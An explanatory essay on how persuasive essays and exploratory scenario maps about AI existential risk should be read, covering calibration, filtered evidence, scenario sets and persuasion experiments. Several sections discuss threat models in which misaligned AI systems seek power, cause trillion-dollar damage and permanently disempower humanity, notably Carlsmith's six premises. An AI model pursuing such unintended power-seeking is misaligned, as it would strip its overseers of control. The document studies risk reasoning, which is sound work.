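# Persuasive Essays and Exploratory Maps in Writing about AI Risk

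## The two forms of writing and what they are judged on

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe. Convergence Analysis, a think tank that studies possible AI futures, counts lasting human disempowerment and dystopia alongside extinction. Writers describe several ways this could happen. People might deliberately use AI systems to cause mass harm. Companies or states might neglect safety as they race one another. An AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended and be too capable for anyone to stop. AI researchers disagree widely about how probable such a catastrophe is, and there are no past cases to settle the question, so what officials and the public believe about the risk depends heavily on what people have written about it.

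Much writing about AI risk takes one of two forms. A thesis-driven essay states a conclusion and selects and orders its material to support it. An exploratory map sets out several possible futures, or the questions they depend on, without arguing for one of them. A good argument can be the quickest way to learn something, and a map can mislead by leaving things out, so it isn't obvious that essays persuade and maps inform. Three outcomes matter in comparing the two forms: whether readers' probabilities become better calibrated, whether people who disagree move closer to agreement or learn why they differ, and whether governments act on the text.

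### Essays and maps

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is a clear example of the persuasive essay. Its author first wrote it for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseers intend. The author concedes a lot near the start by granting that most current language models seem "pretty well aligned". But the title has already stated the conclusion, so the reader knows the rest of the essay is there to support it.

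Maps come in three kinds. The first is the single scenario, a detailed, dated story of how events might go, sometimes with a branch near the end. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows an invented company called OpenBrain from 2025 to two alternative endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story "one of many possible futures" and say they aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend anything. It counts as a map because they argue for no course of action in it and offered prizes for rival scenarios. One could fairly object that it explores only one scenario and opens with a thesis of sorts, that superhuman AI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution.

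The year in their title was the authors' modal forecast, the single most likely date, which can still be improbable. Someone who gives 2027 a 15 percent chance, and every other year less, has 2027 as the mode but thinks it 85 percent likely that the event will come in another year or never. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, may fall years later. The authors' medians were somewhat later than 2027, as they explained in a note added seven months after publication.

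A scenario set describes several contrasting futures, each based on different assumptions about the same uncertainties. *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five. CFG places them on two axes, how fast AI progresses and how much a few developers control the most advanced systems. In "The Plateau", a shortage of useful data holds back progress, while in "Take-off", artificial superintelligence arrives.

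The third kind maps arguments instead of events. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) is a diagram whose boxes hold disputed questions. Arrows marked yes, no or defer lead from these boxes to further hypotheses, kinds of catastrophe and research programmes. One question is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at almost all economically relevant mental work, will behave like a single goal-directed agent. A yes supports the idea that a catastrophic failure would be very hard to spot beforehand, which in turn supports the demand for something close to mathematical proof that a system is safe. A no makes it more reasonable to correct errors as they appear. Two researchers who disagree about the need for proof can trace their disagreement to this question, which is then a crux for them, meaning a question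 whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute.

Cottier and Shah say that the arrows in their diagram stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", not logical necessity. They also acknowledge leaving out premises they judged important but uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as orthogonality, the claim that great intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. That choice is sensible for a diagram meant for those researchers, but an outsider who rejects orthogonality will not find their point of disagreement on it.

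Clarke and colleagues' *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) moves towards quantifying the diagram. It has 26 main parameters, each with a smaller model inside it. An arrow from A to B means that information about A should change the probability of B, whether or not A causes B. Users enter experts' probabilities or their own, and the intended software then draws many random samples to estimate how likely each catastrophe at the end of the diagram would be. Convergence Analysis considers the method fragile, because a tidy diagram of inferences is unlikely to capture such a complex and unprecedented process. Drawing these diagrams also takes a lot of work. Meyer's *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025) presents a system that extracts probabilistic models from ordinary prose and so, if it works well, can turn an essay into a map.

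A text's form does not always match its aim. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. It has the same dated, step-by-step narrative as its predecessor, but the team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, described it as a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The team puts the chance of the plan or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who introduce an interview with Kokotajlo. Such low odds would be awkward for a forecast but are no problem for a proposal, since people often argue for things they do not expect to get. *AI 2040* is a thesis-driven essay by aim, so it should not be judged by whether events follow its story.

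### Confirmatory and exploratory thought

The word "essay" once meant something closer to exploration. Michel de Montaigne, who named the form in 1580, took the word from the French *essayer*, to try. He used his essays to test his own judgement, and he let them wander and contradict one another. Some defenders of today's long AI essays cite him, arguing that a deeply uncertain subject suits a writer who is still working out what to think. That defence fits some of these essays, but hardly those whose writers settled on the conclusion before they began.

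The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock describe this difference as one between exploratory thought, an "evenhanded consideration of alternative points of view", and confirmatory thought, "a one-sided attempt to rationalize a particular point of view". The terms come from their research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to somebody. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, examine when that expectation reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

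Jonathan Haidt, in *The Righteous Mind* (2012), summarizes three conditions that must all hold before accountability produces exploratory thought. Before forming a view, people must learn that they will have to answer for it. They must not know what the audience thinks, and they must believe that the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. The second condition matters because people who know the audience's opinion can satisfy the audience just by agreeing. Otherwise they have to prepare for objections from every side, which improves their thinking. When the conditions don't hold, people tend either to conform to the audience or, as Government Executive (2017) put it in introducing an interview with Tetlock, to defend more stridently what they already believe.

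The evidence for accountability as a remedy is mixed. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which it improved the calibration of people's probabilities and made them take contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which it made people defensive and more committed to failing projects. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found no significant benefit for moral judgements, whether people had to answer for how they reasoned or for the result.

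If the three conditions carry over from the laboratory to authors, a writer can fail to meet them in either form. A writer who has defended a position in public for years does not meet the first, and a writer whose readers mostly share one view does not meet the second. Some forums ask contributors to explain rather than persuade, but that norm applies to the prose and may not change the thinking behind it. Exploratory work can also produce a text with a strong conclusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they were not trying to reach any particular ending, and that they wrote their scenario period by period to the end, then scrapped it and did it again.

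Tetlock and Mellers also draw a distinction that applies to maps, between outcome accountability (answering for whether one was right) and process accountability (answering for how one worked). Kokotajlo and colleagues chose outcome accountability when they published concrete, dated claims so that people could later judge who was right. CFG chose process accountability and published a long account of its method. Both have known weaknesses. People who must answer for outcomes learn to excuse their errors as "just off on timing", and people who must answer for process can turn it into a display of rigour for outsiders.

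### How to build a scenario set

A writer builds a scenario set by first choosing critical uncertainties, usually called parameters. The simplest sets have one. Convergence Analysis gives the example of the economist Anton Korinek, who considered three scenarios: AGI in about five years, AGI in about twenty, and no AGI in the foreseeable future. Adding a second parameter, such as whether the technical problem of AI safety turns out to be easy, middling or hard, gives nine possible futures. Combining parameters matters because they interact. AGI in twenty years may look preferable to AGI in five, but if safety is easy, sooner might be better.

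CFG's researchers listed 25 parameters that could sway major policy or investment decisions, then cut them to nine. They dropped factors that mostly act through the others, such as a global economic crisis, or mostly result from them, such as job losses. They turned each remaining parameter into a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. For instance, "Automated AI R&D" is a yes if AI agents can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

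Next they discarded every future with an all-out AI arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, because they judged that the race would not happen without the automation. They also discarded every future in which one developer is a year ahead of all its rivals, the American lead over China is less than a year, and no international agreement exists. The first rule removes a quarter of the 512 futures and the second an eighth. Allowing for overlap, these two rules alone remove 176.

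The team grouped what remained into about ten families, wrote each as a year-by-year narrative and sent drafts to 20 outside experts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but reviewers suggested a long and wary rivalry instead, so the published set includes both endings. Two of those experts co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the single scenario and the scenario set are not wholly independent.

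Some of the discarded combinations were plausible. CFG left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The choice is defensible, and CFG states it openly, but it means that the proportion of bad endings in the set doesn't indicate how probable a bad ending is. CFG considered attaching likelihoods to the scenarios and decided against it.

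Larger sets of combinations need a computer. Convergence Analysis describes work by Kilian and colleagues with 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. Software reduced these to four scenarios by looking for clusters in the responses to a survey of experts, so the scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated person gives 30 percent, about 30 percent occur. The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which for one forecast is

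(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose that a reader gives 80 percent to the claim that some country will pass a certain AI law this year. If the law passes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Answering 50 percent to everything always earns 0.25. On yes-or-no questions about AI, forecasts on the website Metaculus averaged 0.207, a figure that Convergence Analysis cites as a sign of how hard the subject is.

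If a person believes an event has probability q and states p, their expected score under this formula is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so misstating their belief for effect makes their expected score worse.

A good Brier score takes more than calibration. If three of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 30 percent each time is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.21. Another who says 90 percent for the three that happen and 10 percent for the rest averages 0.01, despite being slightly too cautious throughout. The second forecaster gets the better (lower) score by telling the cases apart. A text might therefore improve its readers' calibration by making them less sure of everything, without teaching them which dangers are real.

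Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in this way. If extinction happens, no one is left to calculate the score. If it does not, o is 0 and the lowest forecast gets the best score, however great the danger was. Similarly, if someone survives one round of Russian roulette, a friend who put the risk at zero gets a better Brier score than one who put it at one in six. Forecasters of ordinary events avoid this problem by averaging over many similar cases, but human extinction has none.

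Tetlock and Mellers list obstacles that also affect less drastic forecasts. A warning may lead people to prevent what it predicted, and then look mistaken. The Year 2000 computer bug is a much-debated example. Another obstacle is that deadlines are arbitrary. An expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five, was wrong about the date yet far closer to the truth than most colleagues.

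Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. The most direct is to score the same people on near-term questions that have since resolved, though skill at two-year forecasts may not extend to fifty-year ones. Another is coherence. Probabilities for outcomes that exclude one another and cover every case must sum to one, so a reader who gives 30 percent to catastrophe and 80 percent to its absence has made a mistake that can be seen without waiting for the outcome. The same check works across time. A constant 1 percent risk each year comes to about 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so anyone who accepts the first figure and calls the second absurd must revise one of those judgments. A third substitute is stability, which means that answers should not change when only irrelevant features of the question do. AI experts do badly on this check, since their survey answers shift a good deal with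 the wording. Failing the coherence or stability check reveals a problem with a person's beliefs, but someone can pass both and still be badly wrong.

### Disagreement and policy uptake

The second outcome has two parts, and a text can achieve either without the other. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that catastrophe is 40 percent likely if advanced AI is goal-directed and 5 percent likely if it is not. Ana thinks advanced AI is 80 percent likely to be goal-directed, while Ben thinks it is 20 percent likely. Ana's probability of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 33 percent, and Ben's is 12 percent. An eloquent essay might raise Ben's estimate to 25 percent without showing either of them what they had disagreed about. A good map might leave both estimates unchanged but show that the whole gap comes from whether advanced AI will be goal-directed, which they could then investigate. A study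 that records only the distance between people's probabilities would detect the essay's effect but not the map's.

Policy uptake ranges from officials reading a text to changing a rule or budget because of it. In between, they may repeat its claims or vocabulary in public, then commission a response such as a hearing or a study, then propose a rule or a sum of money. Vice President JD Vance's reading of *AI 2027* is an example of the first step. Some texts start with an advantage because governments asked for them, though a request secures attention at most. At a summit in 2023, governments asked for the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) so that they would have evidence to inform their decisions.

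The higher the rung, the harder it is to show that the text made the difference, because laws and budgets have many causes. Uptake also doesn't measure accuracy, since a badly calibrated text can reach the top rung. The two can even conflict, because a warning that succeeds in moving a government to remove the danger will later count as a failed prediction.

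## What a careful reader should infer from each form

A reader who wants to learn from an essay or a map has to decide how far it should move their opinion. Probability theory has a standard method, Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

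where H is the claim, E is what the reader has just learned, and the bar means "given". The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Someone at 10 percent who learns a fact that is twice as probable if the claim is true moves from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 percent. A ratio of 1 leaves them where they were, however striking the news.

The hard part is deciding what to count as the evidence, E. The reader has learned that this writer, with these aims, chose to publish these facts, which is slightly different from learning the facts alone.

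### What three good points are worth

Suppose an essayist supports a thesis about AI risk with three true and independent points, each twice as probable if the thesis is right as if it is wrong. Together, the points are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as probable if the thesis is right, which raises a reader's confidence in it from 10 percent to 47 percent.

That is correct if the essayist chose three places to look and reported whatever was there. But suppose there were twenty places to look, each holding a favourable point with probability 1/2 if the thesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. If the thesis is true, the essayist will almost certainly find at least three points. If it is false, the essayist can still expect to find about five, and will find at least three with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.9, or 1.1, and the reader should raise the probability of the thesis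 from 10 percent to about 11. Every point in the essay is still true and favourable, but the evidence is now filtered, meaning that it was chosen by someone who wanted readers to believe a particular conclusion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a simpler case in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* A coin is biased to land heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both biases are equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky answers that the chance that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. If the speaker picked those three tosses in advance, the chance is 89 percent. If the speaker names three heads whenever there are at least three, it is 59 percent. If the speaker always lists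 every head, the other seven tosses were tails and the chance is 6 percent.

The last case has a counterpart in essays, because a weak argument from someone who had every opportunity to find a better one is evidence against the thesis. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *What evidence filtered evidence* turned this into a usable rule, which is to compare the argument presented with the one an equally able advocate could have made if the evidence were evenly balanced. The reader should raise their probability for the thesis if the actual argument is stronger and lower it if it is weaker. Readers who need the rule least, because they know the subject well, will find it easiest to apply.

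Yudkowsky draws a harsher contrast in *The Bottom Line*. A curious inquirer examines the signs and then writes down an estimate that depends on them. A clever arguer writes down the conclusion first, so the conclusion is evidence only of which side paid the arguer more. The blogger dkl9 (2023) objects in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that it is hard to make a convincing case for a false claim, so the existence of a convincing case must be some evidence. Both can be right, since Yudkowsky is talking about the arguer's conclusion and dkl9 about the case for it. The strength of the evidence dkl9 describes depends on the subject. An able writer could probably make a respectable case for several incompatible theses about machines that nobody has built yet, but would find it much harder to do the same for the load a bridge can carry.

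The discount is mainly for newcomers, such as a minister reading a first essay on the subject. Readers who already know the best points on both sides can't infer that an opponent is hiding something new, so they have to respond to the points themselves. Yudkowsky himself warns against using "that argument was filtered" to dismiss anything unwelcome. The discount also applies more to facts than to logic. If an essayist shows that two things the reader already believes imply a third, the reader can check that step, and the essayist's partisanship doesn't weaken it.

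### Rival advocates

Checking of this kind is central to a well-known defence of one-sided argument. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) proposes that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could produce arguments and evaluate those of others. A speaker can persuade listeners who don't trust him by starting from premises they accept and showing that it would be less coherent to reject the conclusion than to accept it. People look for support for what they already think, which leads them astray when they reason alone but does less damage when someone else is looking for support for the opposite view. Mercier and Sperber cite evidence that people who do poorly on standard reasoning problems become skilled when the same problems arise in an argument. Their evolutionary account is a hypothesis. The benefit they describe also depends on exchange, so someone who reads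 an essay and none of the replies sees one side's case without the objections that would test it.

Economists have studied a similar situation in what they call persuasion games, where an interested party can withhold anything but cannot lie, because the audience can verify whatever the party discloses. If buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, a seller with an excellent product will prove that it is excellent. Buyers will then infer that any product whose seller stays silent is less than excellent, so sellers of good products will prove that theirs are good. This continues down the scale until only sellers of the worst products have nothing to gain by disclosing their quality. Buyers this suspicious can therefore learn the quality of every product, even when their only source is a biased seller.

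Real readers are usually more forgiving of omissions, and many don't know what a writer could have disclosed. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), concluded that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and that it is not generally enough when they aren't. In Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica's summary of the paper's positive result, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

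It isn't clear that writing about AI risk meets this condition. People who think the risk is enormous have a reason to publish, and so do people who think it is negligible. Few people campaign for an estimate in between, such as a risk of about 3 percent that comes mostly from causes nobody has described. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about courts, where two opposed advocates do almost as well as one curious inquirer if there are only two possible answers, but many real questions have more.

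Later models differ on whether extra advocates always help. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's (2016) *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, more competition never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative, because each party can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. Their model assumes that gathering information takes no effort or money. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure takes effort or money, a reader can end up worse off with more sources, since each has less reason to disclose if others will. A serious reply to a long essay takes days or weeks of work, so the second model seems closer to the truth here. The lack of a good rebuttal is therefore weak evidence for an essay, unless someone able to write one had the time and a reason to do so.

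### The probability of a story

A single scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose it has ten steps, and a reader gives each an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. At 90 percent a step it is about 35 percent, and reaching 50 percent takes about 93 percent a step. These are generous figures for a dated narrative about companies and governments. Adding a detail can only lower the probability of the whole scenario, although it often makes the story feel more likely.

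A scenario can still be useful when its exact story is unlikely, because readers almost always want to learn about the class of outcomes it illustrates, such as humans losing control of AI by one route or another. Suppose the ten-step story ends in that outcome and has an 11 percent chance of happening, and that the outcome still has a 30 percent chance if events depart from the story at any point. The outcome's total probability is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.30, or about 38 percent. If a critic proves that step six is impossible, the story's probability falls to zero, but the outcome's falls only to about 30 percent. The outcome's probability would also fall to zero if every route needed step six, so criticism of a scenario matters most when it targets a step that the other routes share.

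Readers can also make the opposite mistake and raise the probability of the class too much because the story is coherent. How much they should raise it depends on how easily the author could have written an equally coherent story if the outcome were very unlikely. A good writer could probably do so easily, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A coherent story does answer someone who thought the outcome impossible because they couldn't see how it could happen. If Kokotajlo and colleagues really had no ending in mind for *AI 2027*, the ending they reached is also some evidence of what they believe, and it deserves about as much weight as their judgement.

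### Carlsmith's six premises

Essayists can build a conjunction too, and the best-known example in this field comes with numbers attached. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. They concern what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies. Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks the result far too low, offered quick estimates of his own in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

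| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
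| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Carlsmith's total is about 5 percent and Soares's is about 69 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his own figure to more than 10 percent. He gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had revised. In his replies to Soares, he said he was thinking of raising the probability of the fifth, because a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage might be close to losing control altogether. Doubling that probability to 80 percent would alone bring the total to about 10 percent.

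He treated all these figures as rough. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He was also generally suspicious of the whole picture, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". And he pointed out that the people he talks to most about these questions are heavily selected for being worried about them, which filters his evidence in a way a reader would have trouble detecting.

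Carlsmith argues for a conclusion, that the risk is disturbingly large, so he wrote an essay. But his essay shares one virtue with exploratory maps, because readers can replace his numbers with their own. A reader who now considers the first premise certain can set it to 100 percent, which raises the total to only 8 percent. The two columns also show where he and Soares disagree. Soares's total is 13.4 times Carlsmith's, and a factor of 5.3 comes from just the third and fifth premises, which concern how hard alignment is and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would become total. The comparison is a little loose, because Soares had a somewhat broader class of dangerous systems in mind.

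### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. After an embarrassing American election forecast, Yudkowsky had already named the problem the "multiple stage fallacy". In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best an even chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, whereas prediction markets put the nomination at 75 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website of explanations, allows that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. The mistake was to assume that Trump's odds at each remaining stage would still be even after he had passed the first four.

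A small model shows how multiplying the separate probabilities of each step can go wrong. Imagine that the world is one of two kinds, equally likely. In one, each of six steps has a 90 percent chance of happening. In the other, each has a 10 percent chance. Before anything happens, each step has a 50 percent chance overall, and a forecaster who multiplies the six together gets 1.6 percent. The true figure is about 27 percent, because half the time the world is the kind where all six steps will more likely than not happen. Given that the earlier steps have happened, the correct probabilities are 50 percent for the first step, 82 for the second, 89 for the third and about 90 for each one after that. Once four steps have happened, the last two together have an 81 percent chance, not far from the markets' figure for Trump.

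The errors in this model are in the inputs, not the multiplication. Arbital lists several causes. People may accidentally use unconditional probabilities. Even if they know to use conditional ones, they find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned from seeing the early stages succeed. They prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so adding stages can push any total down, which will tempt a motivated sceptic to add more. They also forget that some stages are optional. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump had won enough delegates in the fifth. Yudkowsky, who once called this approach the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", regards it as a "doomed methodology" and recommends that nobody use it.

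Soares applies the diagnosis to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of *n* steps will tend towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between these. Soares also tests the effect on himself, using a shorter version of the argument that Carlsmith had published with three premises. Soares's own numbers gave 77 percent for the three premises and 69 percent for the six, so splitting the same argument more finely lowered his answer by eight percentage points.

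That is some evidence that the bias is real, though it comes from one person's hurried guesses. It also suggests that the bias is small compared with the dispute, since eight points is much less than the gap between 5 percent and 69 percent. Carlsmith's own three-premise version, with premises at 65, 35 and 20 percent, still comes to about 5 percent, but this agreement is a weak check because he says he deliberately kept his versions consistent.

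### Many routes to the same end

Soares's other objection is that Carlsmith treats disaster as a conjunction of premises, so his calculation counts the failure of any one premise as survival. Soares thinks survival also requires several things to go right. As an illustration, he supposes that it requires at least twenty years of preparation, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture competent enough to solve it. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions give a 22.5 percent chance of survival, even though they look just as moderate as Carlsmith's inputs.

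Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three. If the chance of surviving without the full set is 30 percent, for example, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5 percent to about 46 percent. He had already conceded that his own method has a similar weakness. Multiplying the probabilities of his six premises gives only a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe, because catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Even if the omitted routes were as likely as the one he described, which he doubts, the total chance of catastrophe would only double.

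The total risk from several routes to disaster depends on how the routes are related. If ten routes each have a 5 percent chance and are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. If no two can happen together, it is 50 percent. If they all depend on one underlying cause, so that all or none happen, it is still 5 percent. An essayist who lists ten dangers and leaves the reader to add them up is assuming something about how they are related, usually without saying so. Soares observes that a disjunctive argument with six middling stages pushes the answer towards 63 in 64, so an alarmist can abuse a list of routes just as a sceptic can abuse a list of stages.

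Carlsmith defends decomposition because some claims really are conjunctions. One example is a forecast that next New Year's Day someone will win the lottery and then, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster should multiply probabilities in a case like that. The skill is in dividing an argument into as many parts as it really has and making whatever links them a separate premise. If Trump's strength as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, a forecaster should ask about that strength directly. Carlsmith also notes that using fewer premises can hide a conjunction without removing it, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

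On balance, the defence of the practice seems right, though the critics also seem right that people tend to carry it out badly. Estimating the conclusion directly gives no protection from these errors and leaves nothing for others to inspect. A reader of a six-premise argument can check whether the later probabilities rise, as they should if the premises share causes. It also helps to write out, in the same detail, what survival would require.

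### Five stories for sixty-four futures

A scenario set seems the obvious remedy for too much attention to one route. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five "plausible and stretching" futures to help policymakers test their assumptions: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The office built them from six critical uncertainties. An earlier edition listed uncertainties of this kind, including what the most advanced models will be able to do, who will own them, how safe they will be and what the geopolitical context will be.

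Six uncertainties with only two settings each give 64 combinations. Five narratives cover at most five of these, which would have a combined probability of 8 percent if all 64 were equally likely. Authors can do better by choosing likelier combinations. Suppose that the uncertainties are independent and that each has one setting with a 70 percent chance. The likeliest combination then has a probability of 12 percent and the next four have 5 percent each, so the best five cover 32 percent. Coverage is higher if the uncertainties are correlated, or if each story stands for a family of similar futures, as most authors intend. Even so, a reader who divides 100 percent among the published scenarios has almost certainly left out some possible futures.

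The set should also barely change a reader's mind about which future is coming. Officials who want to span the possibilities would publish much the same five stories whichever future was coming, so the likelihood ratio between any two futures is close to 1. A reader who comes away thinking Take-Off more likely was probably swayed by the writing, unless the stories included facts about current AI that the reader didn't already know.

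The set can help readers interpret later evidence, because someone who has thought through what each future would look like can better judge how probable a new development is under each. If they give Take-Off 20 percent and then see something three times as probable under Take-Off as under the alternatives, their odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 percent. This works only if they also keep some probability for futures that nobody narrated. Otherwise, they will have to count a development that fits none of the five stories as evidence for whichever story it contradicts least.

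## Experiments in which people read or heard the case for AI risk

A careful reader should usually change their views only a little after reading a one-sided essay about machines that nobody has built yet. Researchers have measured how much people's views do change when they read or hear the case for AI risk. Nearly all of them used material that argues for a thesis, and none tested a set of scenarios, so the results apply mainly to essays.

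### Four essays and a placebo

In 2016 Scott Alexander was trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk and wanted to know whether any existing ones were better. For the *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he invited readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay and answer some questions. More than 3,000 did, each assigned one of five essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that advanced AI is dangerous: a popular introduction from the website Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own question-and-answer guide, and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by Sean Carroll, was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation.

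Assigning readers to essays by birth date was nearly as good as random assignment, because birth dates have nothing to do with opinions about AI. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10 percent of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. About 70 percent read to the end. His main measure, chosen in advance, was the answer to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" on a scale from 1 to 10. He reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the differences among the four AI essays were not significant. A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained.

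One weakness of the experiment is that readers could tell what kind of essay they had. A commenter suggested that some gave higher ratings out of politeness, and asked whether the result would be the same if someone "less beloved" ran the trial. Alexander replied that some placebo readers had seemed not to know they were in the placebo group, since they complained that their essay had nothing to do with AI risk. He had also skipped the opening questions for about half the sample, so those readers had no earlier rating to raise. Neither point fully answers the objection, because a reader can give a high rating out of politeness without remembering an earlier one.

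Only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the follow-up. If people whose views had shifted back were less likely to return, the effect faded more than the figures show. Dropout doesn't affect the initial rise, which was measured in a single sitting. The participants also weren't typical members of the public. Only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate, and 60 percent said they knew it at least fairly well. The 38 percent who knew only a little about it moved by 0.8 points, which wasn't clearly different from the average.

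Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. The average rating for the likelihood that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, and for whether it would then defeat humanity from 6.8 to 7.1. The rating for human-level AI before 2100 rose from 5.7 to 5.9. The essays emphasized different steps, so if readers were learning from the content, their ratings should have changed most for the step their essay covered best. Alexander saw little sign of this, though the data were noisy. He wondered whether people who became more worried in general had simply raised all their answers.

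People's level of concern is also a poor measure of how probable they think the danger is. A commenter found four respondents who gave the maximum rating to human-level AI arriving this century, turning hostile and winning, yet rated their concern at 1 or 2. Their answers may have been consistent. Another commenter pointed out that one question assumed nobody made any particular effort to avert the danger, and these respondents may have expected that somebody would.

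### What happens when objections come attached

An essayist can leave out objections, but a map of arguments normally includes them. AI Impacts, a small research group, tested this difference more or less by accident in 2024. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the group's four polls, which surveyed about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one short argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the probability again.

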